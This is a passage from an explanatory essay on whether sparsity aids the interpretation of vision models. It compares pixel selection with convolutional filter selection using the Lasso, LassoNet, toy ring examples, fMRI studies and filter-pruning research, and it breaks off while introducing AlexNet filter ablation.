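# Pixels or convolutional filters: which unit makes sparsity useful for interpreting vision models

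## Images, filters and the kinds of sparsity

Interpretability research tries to make how a machine-learning model works clear enough for a person to check. One of its oldest methods is sparsity. A sparse model uses only a few of the elements available to it, so there is less to check. Sparsity has a good record on tables of measurements but a far more doubtful one on vision models, the neural networks that label photographs or medical scans. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say sparsity is usually part of interpretability for tables but generally not for natural images, and they ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable because it relied on a handful of pixels.

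Much of the disagreement is about whether to count pixels or convolutional filters, the small pattern detectors inside many vision networks. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of both, and of the statistical method that first made short lists of inputs attractive.

### The Lasso and the short list

Suppose a table has one row per patient and one column per measurement, and the task is to predict some number y for each patient. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error, and in practice nearly every column ends up with a nonzero weight. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted fewer, partly for the sake of accuracy and partly because an analyst with many predictors would like to know which ones have the strongest effects. The Lasso picks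 the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where N is the number of rows and xᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j. The left-hand term is the squared error. The right-hand term adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and λ sets the price per unit of weight.

This penalty shrinks the weights and sets some of them to exactly zero, as the case of a single column shows. If the column has mean 0 and variance 1, and y has mean 0, the least-squares weight c is the average of the products xᵢyᵢ. Apart from a constant, the squared-error term is then ½(β − c)². As β moves from zero towards c, the error falls at a rate that starts at |c| and then slows, while the penalty rises at the steady rate λ. If |c| is no larger than λ, any move away from zero adds more penalty than it removes error, so β stays at zero. If |c| is larger, β stops at a distance λ short of c. With λ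 = 0.5, a column with c = 2 gets a weight of 1.5, and a column with c = 0.3 drops out of the model.

Ridge regression, an older technique, penalises squared weights instead. The slope of a square is zero at zero, so a small step away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the weak column keeps a small weight. For a table with many columns, an algorithm can apply the Lasso's one-column rule to each column in turn, using what the other columns leave unexplained, until the weights stop changing much. Analysts usually choose λ by checking predictions on data held back from the fitting.

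A sparse model can use far fewer inputs. Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright's textbook *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* has an example with 349 cancer patients, 15 types of cancer and the activity levels of 4,718 genes. A Lasso-penalised classifier kept 254 genes and misclassified about 10% of patients, compared with 13% for a standard method that used all the genes.

Apart from its accuracy, a short list is useful because a person can look up every item on it. Higuera, Gardiner and Cios (2015), in *Self-Organizing Feature Maps Identify Proteins Critical to Learning in a Mouse Model*, analysed the levels of 77 proteins in the brains of 72 mice, with up to 15 measurements of each protein per mouse. Some of the mice had explored a new cage before receiving an electric shock, which teaches normal mice to fear the cage. Others had received the shock at once, which does not teach normal mice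 this fear. Huang, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cortical Molecular Biomarkers Potentially Associated with Learning in Mice*, found that six of the proteins were enough to tell the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. They used a different selection method from the Lasso, but it produces the same sort of list. Five of the six proteins already had links to learning in the literature. The sixth, BCL2, helps to control cell death and had no clear direct link to learning, so biologists could investigate it further.

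Short lists deserve some caution even here. Huang and colleagues note that their models detect correlations and do not establish causes. They also report that an earlier analysis of the same data singled out twelve proteins, only two of which are among their six. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because when two columns carry much the same information, a model can do equally well with either. If one column is an exact copy of another, the Lasso can split the weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions. A protein's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

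Still, everyone knows what each entry on the list refers to. The BDNF column holds the BDNF level in every row, whichever mouse the row describes. Much of the list's usefulness depends on the columns having fixed, known meanings.

### Pixels as columns

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A grayscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high is a grid of 784 brightness values, and a colour photograph is three such grids, for red, green and blue. An analyst can lay out each grayscale image's 784 values in a row, stack the rows into a table and run a feature-selection method on it. Each column of the table then corresponds to one pixel position, such as row 10, column 14 of the picture.

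Simple neural networks do treat images this way, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that if someone shuffled the pixels of every image by the same fixed scheme and retrained such a network, it would reach the same accuracy, although the pictures would look like static to a human.

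A pixel column keeps one meaning from image to image only if the images are registered, that is, aligned so that a given position shows the same part of the scene in each. Passport photographs are roughly registered because the rules fix where the face goes, but in holiday snapshots the pixel that shows a nose in one may show sky in the next.

### What a filter does

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a network applies at every position of an image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum. Here is a filter with nine weights on an image that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right:

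```
image             filter         feature map

0 0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1       -1  0  1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers nine zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, its last column covers three bright pixels, and the sum is 3. At the far right, all nine pixels are bright, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0 again. The grid of sums is the filter's feature map. It is smaller than the image because a 3-by-3 filter fits into a 4-by-6 image in only two positions vertically and four horizontally. The map is nonzero only around the vertical edge. A horizontal edge would give zeros throughout, since each row of the filter would cover three equal pixels.

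If the edge moves one pixel to the right, every row of the image becomes 0 0 0 0 1 1. Both rows of the feature map become 0 0 3 3, which is the same response shifted one place to the right. The pixel in the fourth column, however, changes from 1 to 0. For a model that relied only on that pixel, the input would have changed completely, even though the image still shows a dark area next to a bright one.

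Filters are usually learned rather than written by hand. Their weights start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. In a small demonstration from Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a two-weight filter starts from random values and learns from a single image and the desired output. After ten training steps, its weights are about 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 of the hand-made edge detector that produced that output.

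Using the same nine weights everywhere assumes that a visual feature such as a whisker means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* works through the weight counts for a one-megapixel grayscale image. A layer with a separate weight from every pixel to every cell of an equally large output grid needs a trillion weights. If shifting the image must always shift the output correspondingly, the layer has to use the same weights at every position, which reduces the count to about four million. Also limiting each output cell to its 3-by-3 neighbourhood reduces the count to nine.

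Weight sharing guarantees the same calculation at every position, but not that the result means the same thing at each one. The textbook's example is an eye near the top of a passport photograph and a nostril lower down. If the two patches look identical, a single convolutional layer cannot use their positions to tell them apart.

### Feature maps, pooling and depth

One filter responds to one pattern, so a network uses many side by side. A layer that turns a colour image into 64 feature maps has 64 filters, each with 27 weights, nine for each of red, green and blue. A filter in the next layer takes all 64 maps as input, so it has 64 × 9 = 576 weights. A filter and its feature map form one unit, which many authors call a channel. In a network without convolutions, a unit is a single neuron.

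Between layers, networks usually replace negative responses with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Many also use pooling, which replaces each small block of a feature map with the block's largest or average value. This gives a little tolerance to small movements. With 2-by-2 blocks, the map 0 3 3 0 from the example pools to 3 3 under the maximum rule, and the shifted map 0 0 3 3 pools to 0 3. In tests from Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling*, shifting an isolated response by one pixel leaves the pooled map unchanged only when the response stays within its block, which happens for half of the starting columns.

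Global pooling goes further and reduces a whole feature map to a single number. The maximum is 3 for both maps above, wherever the edge lies. With 64 filters, each image becomes a row of 64 numbers, so the data form a table again, with columns that stand for filters instead of positions. This makes it tempting to treat filters as a biologist treats proteins. Much of the dispute is about whether a filter's column deserves the same confidence as BDNF's.

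Units in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image. A unit in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on a 3-by-3 patch of the first layer's maps, which covers 5 by 5 pixels of the image, and a unit in the third layer depends on 7 by 7 pixels. According to Christoph Molnar's chapter *Learned Features*, the first layers usually learn edges and simple textures, the middle layers learn more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers learn objects or parts of objects.

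### Four things that can be sparse

"Sparse" can describe at least four different properties of a vision model, and people often switch from one to another when arguing about interpretability. For example, a small network that applies 64 filters of nine weights each to 28-by-28 grayscale images could be sparse in any of the following ways.

| Kind | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Input sparsity | The network uses 50 of the 784 pixel positions and ignores the rest in every image | All 64 filters |
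| Filter sparsity | Only 8 of the 64 filters stay in use | All 784 pixels as input |
| Weight sparsity | Each filter keeps three nonzero weights out of nine, 192 out of 576 in all | All 64 filters and their feature maps |
| Activation sparsity | Any one image produces responses in about five feature maps, and another image in a different five | Every filter and every weight |

Some kinds of sparsity imply others. Removing a filter removes its nine weights, so filter sparsity always lowers the number of weights. But deleting two thirds of the weights, spread evenly, saves storage but leaves the same number of feature maps to inspect. Activation sparsity concerns how many units respond to a given image, so it does not depend on the network's size. The protein list is an example of input sparsity. Using its success to argue for a network with few nonzero weights requires a further argument,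 which is often missing.

Most sparse networks come from pruning, the removal of weights or filters from a trained network, usually followed by some retraining to recover accuracy. Recent work prunes mainly to save memory and computation. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 300 papers in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* and concluded that such methods can make a model 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy. Researchers in the late 1980s had reported that pruning also made networks easier to interpret, but those networks had only tens or hundreds of weights. Hoefler and colleagues considered it an open question whether sparsity significantly helps in interpreting networks with millions or billions of weights.

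The same image can be sparse or dense, depending on how one describes it. *Statistical Learning with Sparsity* reproduces a 2008 example by Candès and Wakin, who used a one-megapixel photograph. Nearly every pixel has a nonzero value, so the photograph is not sparse as a list of pixels. They rewrote it as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes and positions, kept the 25,000 largest coefficients and set the other 97.5% to zero. The reconstructed photograph is hard to tell from the original, but a list of 25,000 wavelet coefficients doesn't make the photograph easier to understand.

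Sparse vision models raise two questions. The first is which unit to count when measuring sparsity: pixels, filters, regions of a particular image, or combinations of filters. The second is whether a person understands a model better when it uses only a few of these units.

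## The case against selecting pixels

*LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) argues near its end that for most images, raw inputs are the wrong thing to select. Pixels are the obvious unit to try first, because image models take them as input and statisticians already know how to select inputs. The same paper extended the Lasso to neural networks and tested the result on protein levels, speech and small images.

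### How LassoNet removes an input

In a linear model each input has one weight, and setting it to zero removes the input. In a neural network each input feeds every unit of the first hidden layer, perhaps several hundred of them. A penalty on individual weights could set most of these to zero and still leave the network dependent on the input. LassoNet therefore gives each input one extra weight that acts as a switch. Its prediction is

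f(x) = θᵀx + g(x)

Here x is the list of inputs, and θᵀx is a linear model, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, that connects the inputs directly to the output. The other part, g, is an ordinary neural network. Training minimises

L + λ‖θ‖₁, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every input j and hidden unit k

L is the prediction error on the training data, and ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the θⱼ, as in the Lasso. Wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to unit k in the first hidden layer of g. The analyst chooses M, which is 10 by default.

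With M = 10, an input whose θⱼ is 0.02 can have first-layer weights anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. If θⱼ is zero, those weights must be zero too. Later layers receive only the first layer's output, so the input can no longer affect the network's output, and no other part of the network needs a penalty. Setting M to zero switches g off and leaves the plain Lasso. As M grows without limit, the constraint stops limiting the weights and LassoNet becomes an ordinary network.

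Training alternates between two steps. The first is a normal gradient step, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and ignores the penalty and the constraint. The second takes each input separately and moves its weights to the nearest values that obey the constraint, after allowing for the penalty. Suppose an input has a linear weight of 0.2 and a single first-layer weight of 0.6, with M = 1 and a penalty of 0.2 for this step. The Lasso's rule would shrink the linear weight to zero. LassoNet sets both weights to 0.3, because the large first-layer weight raises the linear one. In general, an input is removed only when |θⱼ| + M Σₖ|Wⱼₖ| is no larger than the penalty. Large first-layer weights can therefore keep an input in the network even if it matters only in combination with others, which is a real advantage for images.

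The search runs from dense to sparse. It starts with a network trained on all the inputs, raises λ by a small percentage, continues training from the current weights, and repeats this until no inputs are left. This gives the analyst a series of models for roughly the computation needed to train one. Lasso software usually works in the opposite direction. Lemhadri and colleagues tried both on a table of Boston house prices and found that the dense-to-sparse models made smaller errors on new data, while the sparse-to-dense search got stuck in poor solutions. Because the penalty leaves the surviving weights somewhat too small, they recommend retraining on the chosen inputs when accuracy matters.

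LassoNet is no longer the strongest method of its kind. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) reran LassoNet's comparison on six datasets, and the better versions of a newer technique beat LassoNet at almost every number of inputs. But a better selector applied to pixels still returns a list of pixel positions, so the objection to such lists does not depend on how well LassoNet works.

### The argument from shifting meaning

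LassoNet selects globally, keeping the same inputs for every example. (Methods that choose different pixels for each image need a separate discussion.) Lemhadri and colleagues point out that a given pixel does not mean the same thing in every example unless the images are perfectly registered. They conclude that sparsity over pixels does not help in such cases and suggest selecting convolutional filters instead. They argue this in only a few sentences and offer no experiment, but a toy example makes the argument precise.

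Take eight pixels arranged in a ring, so that pixel 8 is next to pixel 1. Every image has two bright pixels (1) and six dark ones (0). In class A the bright pixels are adjacent. In class B there is one dark pixel between them. The two classes are equally common, and the pattern is equally likely to start at any of the eight positions. Here are two images from each class:

```
class A    1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0
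class B    1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0
```

Pixel 3 is bright in class A when the pattern starts at pixel 2 or 3, and in class B when it starts at pixel 1 or 3. That is a quarter of the time in both classes, and the same holds for every other pixel. Someone who sees just one pixel can therefore only guess the class, with 50% accuracy.

The Lasso does no better with all eight. If the labels are +1 for class A and −1 for class B, every pixel has exactly zero covariance with the label over the whole population, so the Lasso selects nothing, however small λ is. In a finite sample it might select a few pixels because of chance correlations, but it would select different ones in a new sample.

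Looking at several pixels jointly helps, but not much if they are neighbours. This table counts what pixels 1 to 3 show for the eight possible placements of each pattern:

| Pixels 1, 2, 3 | Placements in class A | Placements in class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best rule for a model restricted to three adjacent pixels is to pick the more frequent class in each row. This is right for 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11 of the 16 placements, or about 69%.

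A filter with the two weights [1, 1] solves the problem. It moves round the ring and adds each pixel to its neighbour. Global max pooling then takes the largest sum, which is 2 for every image in class A and 1 for every image in class B, wherever the pattern lies.

Selecting pixels would work if the images were registered so that both patterns always started at pixel 1. Class A would then always be 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 and class B always 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. Pixel 2 alone would separate them, and the Lasso could find it. Pixel 2 would also be easy to interpret, because it would show whether the place next to the first bright pixel is filled.

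Suppose a nonlinear network such as LassoNet keeps only pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the unregistered ring. Two adjacent pixels always include exactly one odd-numbered pixel, whereas two pixels with one pixel between them are either both odd or both even. So one bright pixel among the four means class A, and none or two means class B. The network could be right every time with half its inputs. But a person who saw only the list of selected pixels would have no reason to think of adjacency, and might well conclude that something special happens at odd positions, even though the even-numbered pixels would work just as well.

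Larger images give similar results. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses 64-by-64 images of a T-shaped or L-shaped block on a noisy background. When the T always appeared near the top left and the L near the bottom right, a linear model classified between 87.5% and 100% of test images correctly, depending on the background. When the shapes varied in position and were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, the linear model did no better than chance, while a convolutional network reached 99.9% or more.

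A fully connected network, which has no filters, still scored between 89% and 99.5% on the moving shapes. Pixels therefore remain usable as inputs when objects move, provided that the model has enough of them and can combine them. Movement does rule out a single map of the important pixels. Clark and colleagues could average their explanations over all images when the shapes stayed in place, but had no fixed pattern to compare such an average with when the shapes moved. They also warn that they had to make the moving shapes stand out from the background more strongly than objects usually do in real pictures.

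### Fifty pixels from a centred image

Lemhadri and colleagues nevertheless tested LassoNet on three sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains items of clothing, both in 28-by-28-pixel grayscale. COIL-20 contains 20-by-20-pixel pictures of 20 objects, each photographed from 72 angles. For each set, LassoNet selected 50 pixels, and a new network with one hidden layer learned to classify the images from those pixels alone.

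| Images | Pixels available | Accuracy with all pixels | Accuracy with 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.928 | 0.873 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| COIL-20 | 400 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

The justification for these tests, which may seem to contradict the paper's own argument, is that the objects are centred, so each pixel can meaningfully count as a separate feature. Lemhadri and colleagues took this description of the data from *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction* (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019), which tested another selection method on the same datasets. On MNIST, that method chose 20 pixels from which a second network could redraw most digits recognisably.

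Centring aligns the object as a whole but not its parts. A pixel covered by the top bar of one writer's 7 may be blank in another writer's 7. In COIL-20 the objects turn through a full circle in steps of five degrees, so a given pixel shows the front of an object in one picture and its back in another. LassoNet did best on this dataset, which suggests that good accuracy does not require pixels with a stable meaning. One explanation for the score is that Lemhadri and colleagues assigned 70% of the pictures to training at random, so about nine in ten test pictures had a near-duplicate in the training set, taken from five degrees to one side.

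Judged by accuracy, selecting pixels works about as well as selecting proteins. On the mouse data, using 50 of the 77 proteins reduced accuracy from 0.990 to 0.958, a loss of 3.2 percentage points. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 3.3 points, even though LassoNet discarded a far larger share of the inputs. The loss on MNIST was larger, with the error rate rising from 7.2% to 12.7%. If selecting pixels is a worse idea than selecting proteins, the reason must be what a person can learn from the list of selected inputs.

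The selected pixels show where the images carry information on average. In *Binary Stochastic Filtering*, Trelin and Procházka (2019) gave every MNIST pixel a learned probability of reaching the classifier and penalised high probabilities. The pixels that kept high probabilities lay in the central part of the image, where most of the digit is. They describe such maps as showing the regions richest in information, averaged over the whole dataset. Such a map could help someone design a cheaper sensor, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to loops, corners or stroke thickness.

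Principal feature analysis, one of LassoNet's competitors, chooses pixels by how they vary together, without using the labels. Its 50 MNIST pixels gave an accuracy of 0.873, the same as LassoNet's, which were chosen to tell the digits apart. The two lists may differ, but the equal accuracy also makes it hard to treat LassoNet's list as an account of what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

The most readable result in the paper comes from a narrower task, telling 5s from 6s. Lemhadri and colleagues took a model with 220 active pixels and measured how much brightening each one raised the predicted probability of a 6. The largest effects were at the bottom left, where a 6 has the stroke that closes its loop and a 5 usually has a gap. This explanation makes sense because the two digits are roughly aligned and differ mainly in one place. The reader also needs to see the size of each pixel's effect laid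 over sample digits, and to know what a 5 and a 6 look like, because a list of 220 coordinates would be of little use on its own.

A recent replication casts doubt on whether the lists are short. Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, ran LassoNet ten times on a larger set of MNIST images without fixing the number of pixels at 50. It kept 413 of the 784 pixels on average and reached 95.1% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network using all of them. The runs gave widely different estimates of how many pixels the task needs, with a standard deviation of 171. On Fashion-MNIST, LassoNet kept 541 pixels on average, and its accuracy was still more than four percentage points below the ordinary network's.

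Tan and colleagues suggest that a single pixel carries little information, and that a strict preference for few inputs tends to miss useful features such as lines and textures, which are combinations of pixels. Their method first forms weighted combinations of pixels, then selects among them. It reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST using 457 pixels, more than LassoNet used. This result fits their explanation but does not establish it, because the method also shrinks the rest of the network, which could raise accuracy by itself.

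### Three complaints that are easy to confuse

Someone who objects to pixel selection may mean that a pixel is uninformative on its own, that its meaning shifts from image to image, or that nobody can read the selected set. All three problems occur in the unregistered ring, but they don't always occur together, and they call for different remedies.

A pixel can have a stable meaning and still be uninformative alone. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, every image contains both the T and the L, always in the same two places. Each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign. A pixel inside the T belongs to the T in every image, but its value is raised as often as it is lowered in both classes. The linear model again did no better than chance. Networks that could combine pixels scored at least 99.9%,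 so the solution in this case is a nonlinear model, such as LassoNet. Tan and colleagues explain LassoNet's results with a similar objection to pixels, which would apply to perfectly aligned images as much as to snapshots.

The Lasso can also select a pixel that has no meaning of its own. If class A instead has three adjacent bright pixels in the ring and class B has two, any given pixel is bright in three eighths of the images in class A and a quarter of those in class B. Guessing "A" when it is bright and "B" when it is dark is right in 9 cases out of 16. The pixel is therefore slightly informative, and the Lasso will select it if λ is small enough. Yet the pixel may be the left end of the pattern in one image, the middle in the next and background in a third. Real photographs contain many clues like this, such as a blue top corner that makes an outdoor scene more likely whether it shows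 sky or a painted wall.

To understand a set of selected pixels, a reader needs some idea of how the model combines them. A list of inputs does not provide this, as the four odd-numbered pixels in the ring illustrate. The list should also come out much the same when someone repeats the analysis. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) criticises the original method on this point because LassoNet chooses inputs only by how well they predict. Some spurious inputs may be sensitive to tiny changes in the data, which would make the selection hard to reproduce. Lists of selected proteins can have the same weakness, so instability is an objection to careless feature selection in general rather than to pixels in particular.

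The same pixel position can mean different things in different images. This is the most serious of the three complaints and the only one specific to images. The other two have possible remedies, since a nonlinear model can use pixels that are uninformative alone, and a better algorithm may select a more stable set of pixels. But no algorithm can give a pixel position a fixed meaning when the images are not aligned, so the analyst has to align them or select something other than positions.

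### When images are aligned

In brain imaging, researchers do align the images. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of nerve activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Software can stretch each person's scan to fit a standard brain, so a given voxel lies in roughly the same anatomical place in everyone.

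Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017), in *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, used 1,344 such scans from 16 men who were looking at pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Each scan had 122,128 voxels after alignment and the removal of voxels unlikely to be grey matter. They trained a Lasso model on 15 of the men to tell from a scan which sort of picture a man was seeing, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 16. The models were right 86.3% of the time on average and used only 0.64% of the voxels, or about 780.

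The averaged Lasso map had 61 clusters of voxels, and an anatomical atlas identifies the main ones. The strongest was in the left middle occipital gyrus, a visual area, which is plausible for a task that involves looking at pictures. Others were in the frontal lobe and the cerebellum. Nobody could compile a comparable atlas for the pixels of ordinary photographs, so this result supports Lemhadri and colleagues' condition about registration, that selecting positions can be informative when they correspond across images.

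It is less informative about individual voxels, though. Any two of the 16 models had 14 training subjects in common, yet the sets of voxels they selected overlapped by only 53% on average. Baldassarre and colleagues name correlation between inputs as a key source of this instability. Neighbouring voxels carry much the same signal, especially here, because the researchers had blurred the scans over 8 millimetres and each voxel was only 3 millimetres wide. The Lasso can then choose between neighbours almost arbitrarily. *Randomized Structural Sparsity via Constrained Block Subsampling* (2014) similarly criticises plain sparse models for picking scattered voxels that are hard to interpret and leaving out many relevant ones.

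A related method, the elastic net, adds ridge regression's squared penalty to the Lasso's, which tends to keep correlated voxels together. When Baldassarre and colleagues tuned it for accuracy alone, it scored 88.0% and used 84% of the voxels, so two models of similar accuracy gave opposite impressions of how much of the brain was involved. Tuning for both accuracy and agreement between the models reduced the elastic net to 3% of the voxels, with 84% overlap and 84.1% accuracy. Under the same rule, four sparse methods with quite different penalties pointed to largely the same main regions. These regions, which the atlas names, were more reproducible than the individual voxels.

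Standard alignment has limits because brains differ in fine detail. *Sparse Overlapping Sets Lasso for Multitask Learning* (2013) compared two methods of analysing several people's scans together, with no alignment beyond what the raw data had. The first method required any voxel selected for one person to be selected for everyone. The second favoured the same neighbourhoods across people but let the exact voxels differ, and it made significantly fewer errors.

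## The case for selecting convolutional filters

A convolutional filter makes the same calculation at every position in an image, so a network that drops a vertical-edge filter loses the same measurement in every photograph, wherever the edges lie. A list of selected filters therefore applies to all images, even if they aren't aligned, much as a list of selected proteins applies to all mice.

Lemhadri and colleagues call this "filter sparsity" and expect it to make models more interpretable and reduce architecture search, the trial and error by which engineers decide, among other things, how many filters each layer should have. An engineer could start with too many filters and let the selection method remove the surplus. The researchers suggest using the same approach to select hidden units in autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few such units and then reconstruct it.

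Lemhadri and colleagues planned to apply LassoNet to the output of one or more convolutional layers but left this for future work. In a talk in April 2021, Lemhadri listed filter selection as an extension but showed no results. The web page for their software, which cites references as recent as 2024, still describes support for convolutional layers as work in progress. Other researchers have built closely related methods, though mostly to make networks faster.

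### Turning feature maps into columns

Global pooling can turn the feature maps into the table of columns that LassoNet needs. With the pooled responses z₁, z₂, … in place of pixels, the prediction becomes

f = θᵀz + g(z)

and the constraint stays as before. Once θⱼ is zero, the engineer can delete filter j.

The ring of eight pixels shows what such a list would look like. In class A the two bright pixels are adjacent, and in class B they have one dark pixel between them. Suppose the network has three filters and takes the largest response of each:

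| Filter | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | 2 | 1 |
| [1, 0, 1] | 1 | 2 |
| [1, −1] | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are the same wherever the pattern starts. The third filter gives the same response to both classes, so any penalty removes it. Either of the other two separates the classes perfectly. A person who sees [1, 1] on the list can work out that the model detects adjacent bright pixels. As with proteins, though, if [1, 0, 1] were missing from the list, that would not show that it is irrelevant.

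This procedure assumes that the filters have finished training. If they keep changing, the penalty can shrink without removing any filters. Doubling a filter's weights doubles its pooled response, and halving θⱼ and the matching weights in g then halves the penalty without changing the predictions. Repeating this makes the penalty as small as one likes, so the filters need a fixed scale. *Pruning Very Deep Neural Network Channels for Efficient Inference* (2022), which uses the Lasso to choose among feature maps, fixes the scale by holding the overall size of each map's outgoing weights at 1.

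Pooling also discards positions. A 6 and a 9 each have a loop and a tail, so small filters that detect loops and tails would give similar pooled responses to both. A network can avoid this by pooling only after deeper layers, whose units respond to larger patterns, or by not pooling and treating the whole map as a group.

A 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image produces 26 × 26 = 676 responses, each with its own weight in the next layer. The group Lasso keeps or drops all of them together. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives its penalty as

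λ Σ_g √n_g ‖β_g‖₂

where β_g is the list of weights in group g, n_g is the number of weights in it, and ‖β_g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, in other words the length of the list as a vector. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated columns, the rule is the Lasso's one-column rule applied to this length. Take a group with the weights 0.3 and 0.4, whose length is 0.5. If the group's penalty is 0.6, both weights become zero. If it is 0.2, the length shrinks to 0.3 and the weights to 0.18 and 0.24. The group never loses one weight and keeps the other.

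LassoNet already has a version for groups of inputs. *Sparse and geometry-aware generalisation of the mutual information for joint discriminative clustering* (2023) puts a group penalty on the direct linear connection and forces the rest of the network to drop every group that this connection drops. Treating each feature map as one group would make this method select filters.

Engineers who prune networks usually penalise the filters. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) applies the group Lasso to the weights of whole filters during training. *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (2017) uses batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each filter's responses to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. A Lasso penalty on these factors drives some towards zero, and the engineer removes the corresponding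 filters.

These methods can select different filters because they measure error differently. Network slimming penalises γ while the network learns its task, so a filter is kept if it helps with that task. The Lasso method for feature maps keeps the maps that best reproduce the layer's original output, whether or not that output matters for the final label. Someone reading a list of selected filters needs to know whether they were chosen to preserve task performance or the layer's output.

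### Filters that fall silent without a sparsity penalty

Filters can also become inactive when sparsity is not a training goal. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018) reports that, in ordinary networks trained with batch normalisation and ReLU, some filters stopped responding to any training image. Setting these filters to zero did not change the test error.

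The effect depends on regularisation, which engineers routinely use to limit overfitting by pulling the weights towards zero. Its two forms are L2 regularisation, the squared penalty from ridge regression, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. Neither should produce exact zeros in a linear model. The effect also depends on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, while Adam adapts the step size to each weight.

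Mehta and colleagues' main network had seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the result for each combination at the regularisation strength with the lowest test error.

| Training method | Silent filters, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Silent filters, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
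| Adam with L2 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam with weight decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SGD with L2 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% | 37.4% |

SGD also made filters inactive under stronger regularisation, but accuracy clearly fell. Without regularisation, almost no filters became inactive under either optimiser. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at most 0.2% of the same network's filters became inactive when it was trained with Adam and L2. In VGG-16, a larger network, 292 filters, or about 7%, became inactive on ImageNet.

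In Mehta and colleagues' explanation, an image has no influence on how training adjusts a filter when the ReLU sets the filter's response to that image to zero. The prediction error therefore rarely corrects a filter that responds to few images, while regularisation shrinks it at every step. If the corrections are rare enough, the filter dies. Adam seems to learn more of these selective filters. It also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which strengthens the effect of L2 regularisation on weights that receive little other gradient.

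If this explanation is right, fewer filters should go silent when batches, the groups of images processed between updates, are larger, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an image that a selective filter responds to. On CIFAR-100, the share of silent filters fell from 57% with batches of 20 images to 29% with batches of 160.

The number of surviving filters depends on the optimiser and the batch size as well as on the images, so a short list of survivors may reveal little about which patterns matter for the task. The filters that die are those that respond to the fewest images, and some of them may have been the easiest to name. In *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Mehta and colleagues add that filters that respond to nearly everything may be just as uninformative. These survive because removing them hurts accuracy, at least until the network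 is retrained.

### Removing AlexNet's filters one at a time

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, pruned filters specifically to make a network easier to understand. They consider filters the natural units to remove because filters are, in their view, the smallest meaningful components of a convolutional network. They mainly studied AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers.

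They measure a filter's importance by deleting it. For filter i in layer L, the classification accuracy reduction is

CAR(i, L) = accuracy of the full network − accuracy without filter i

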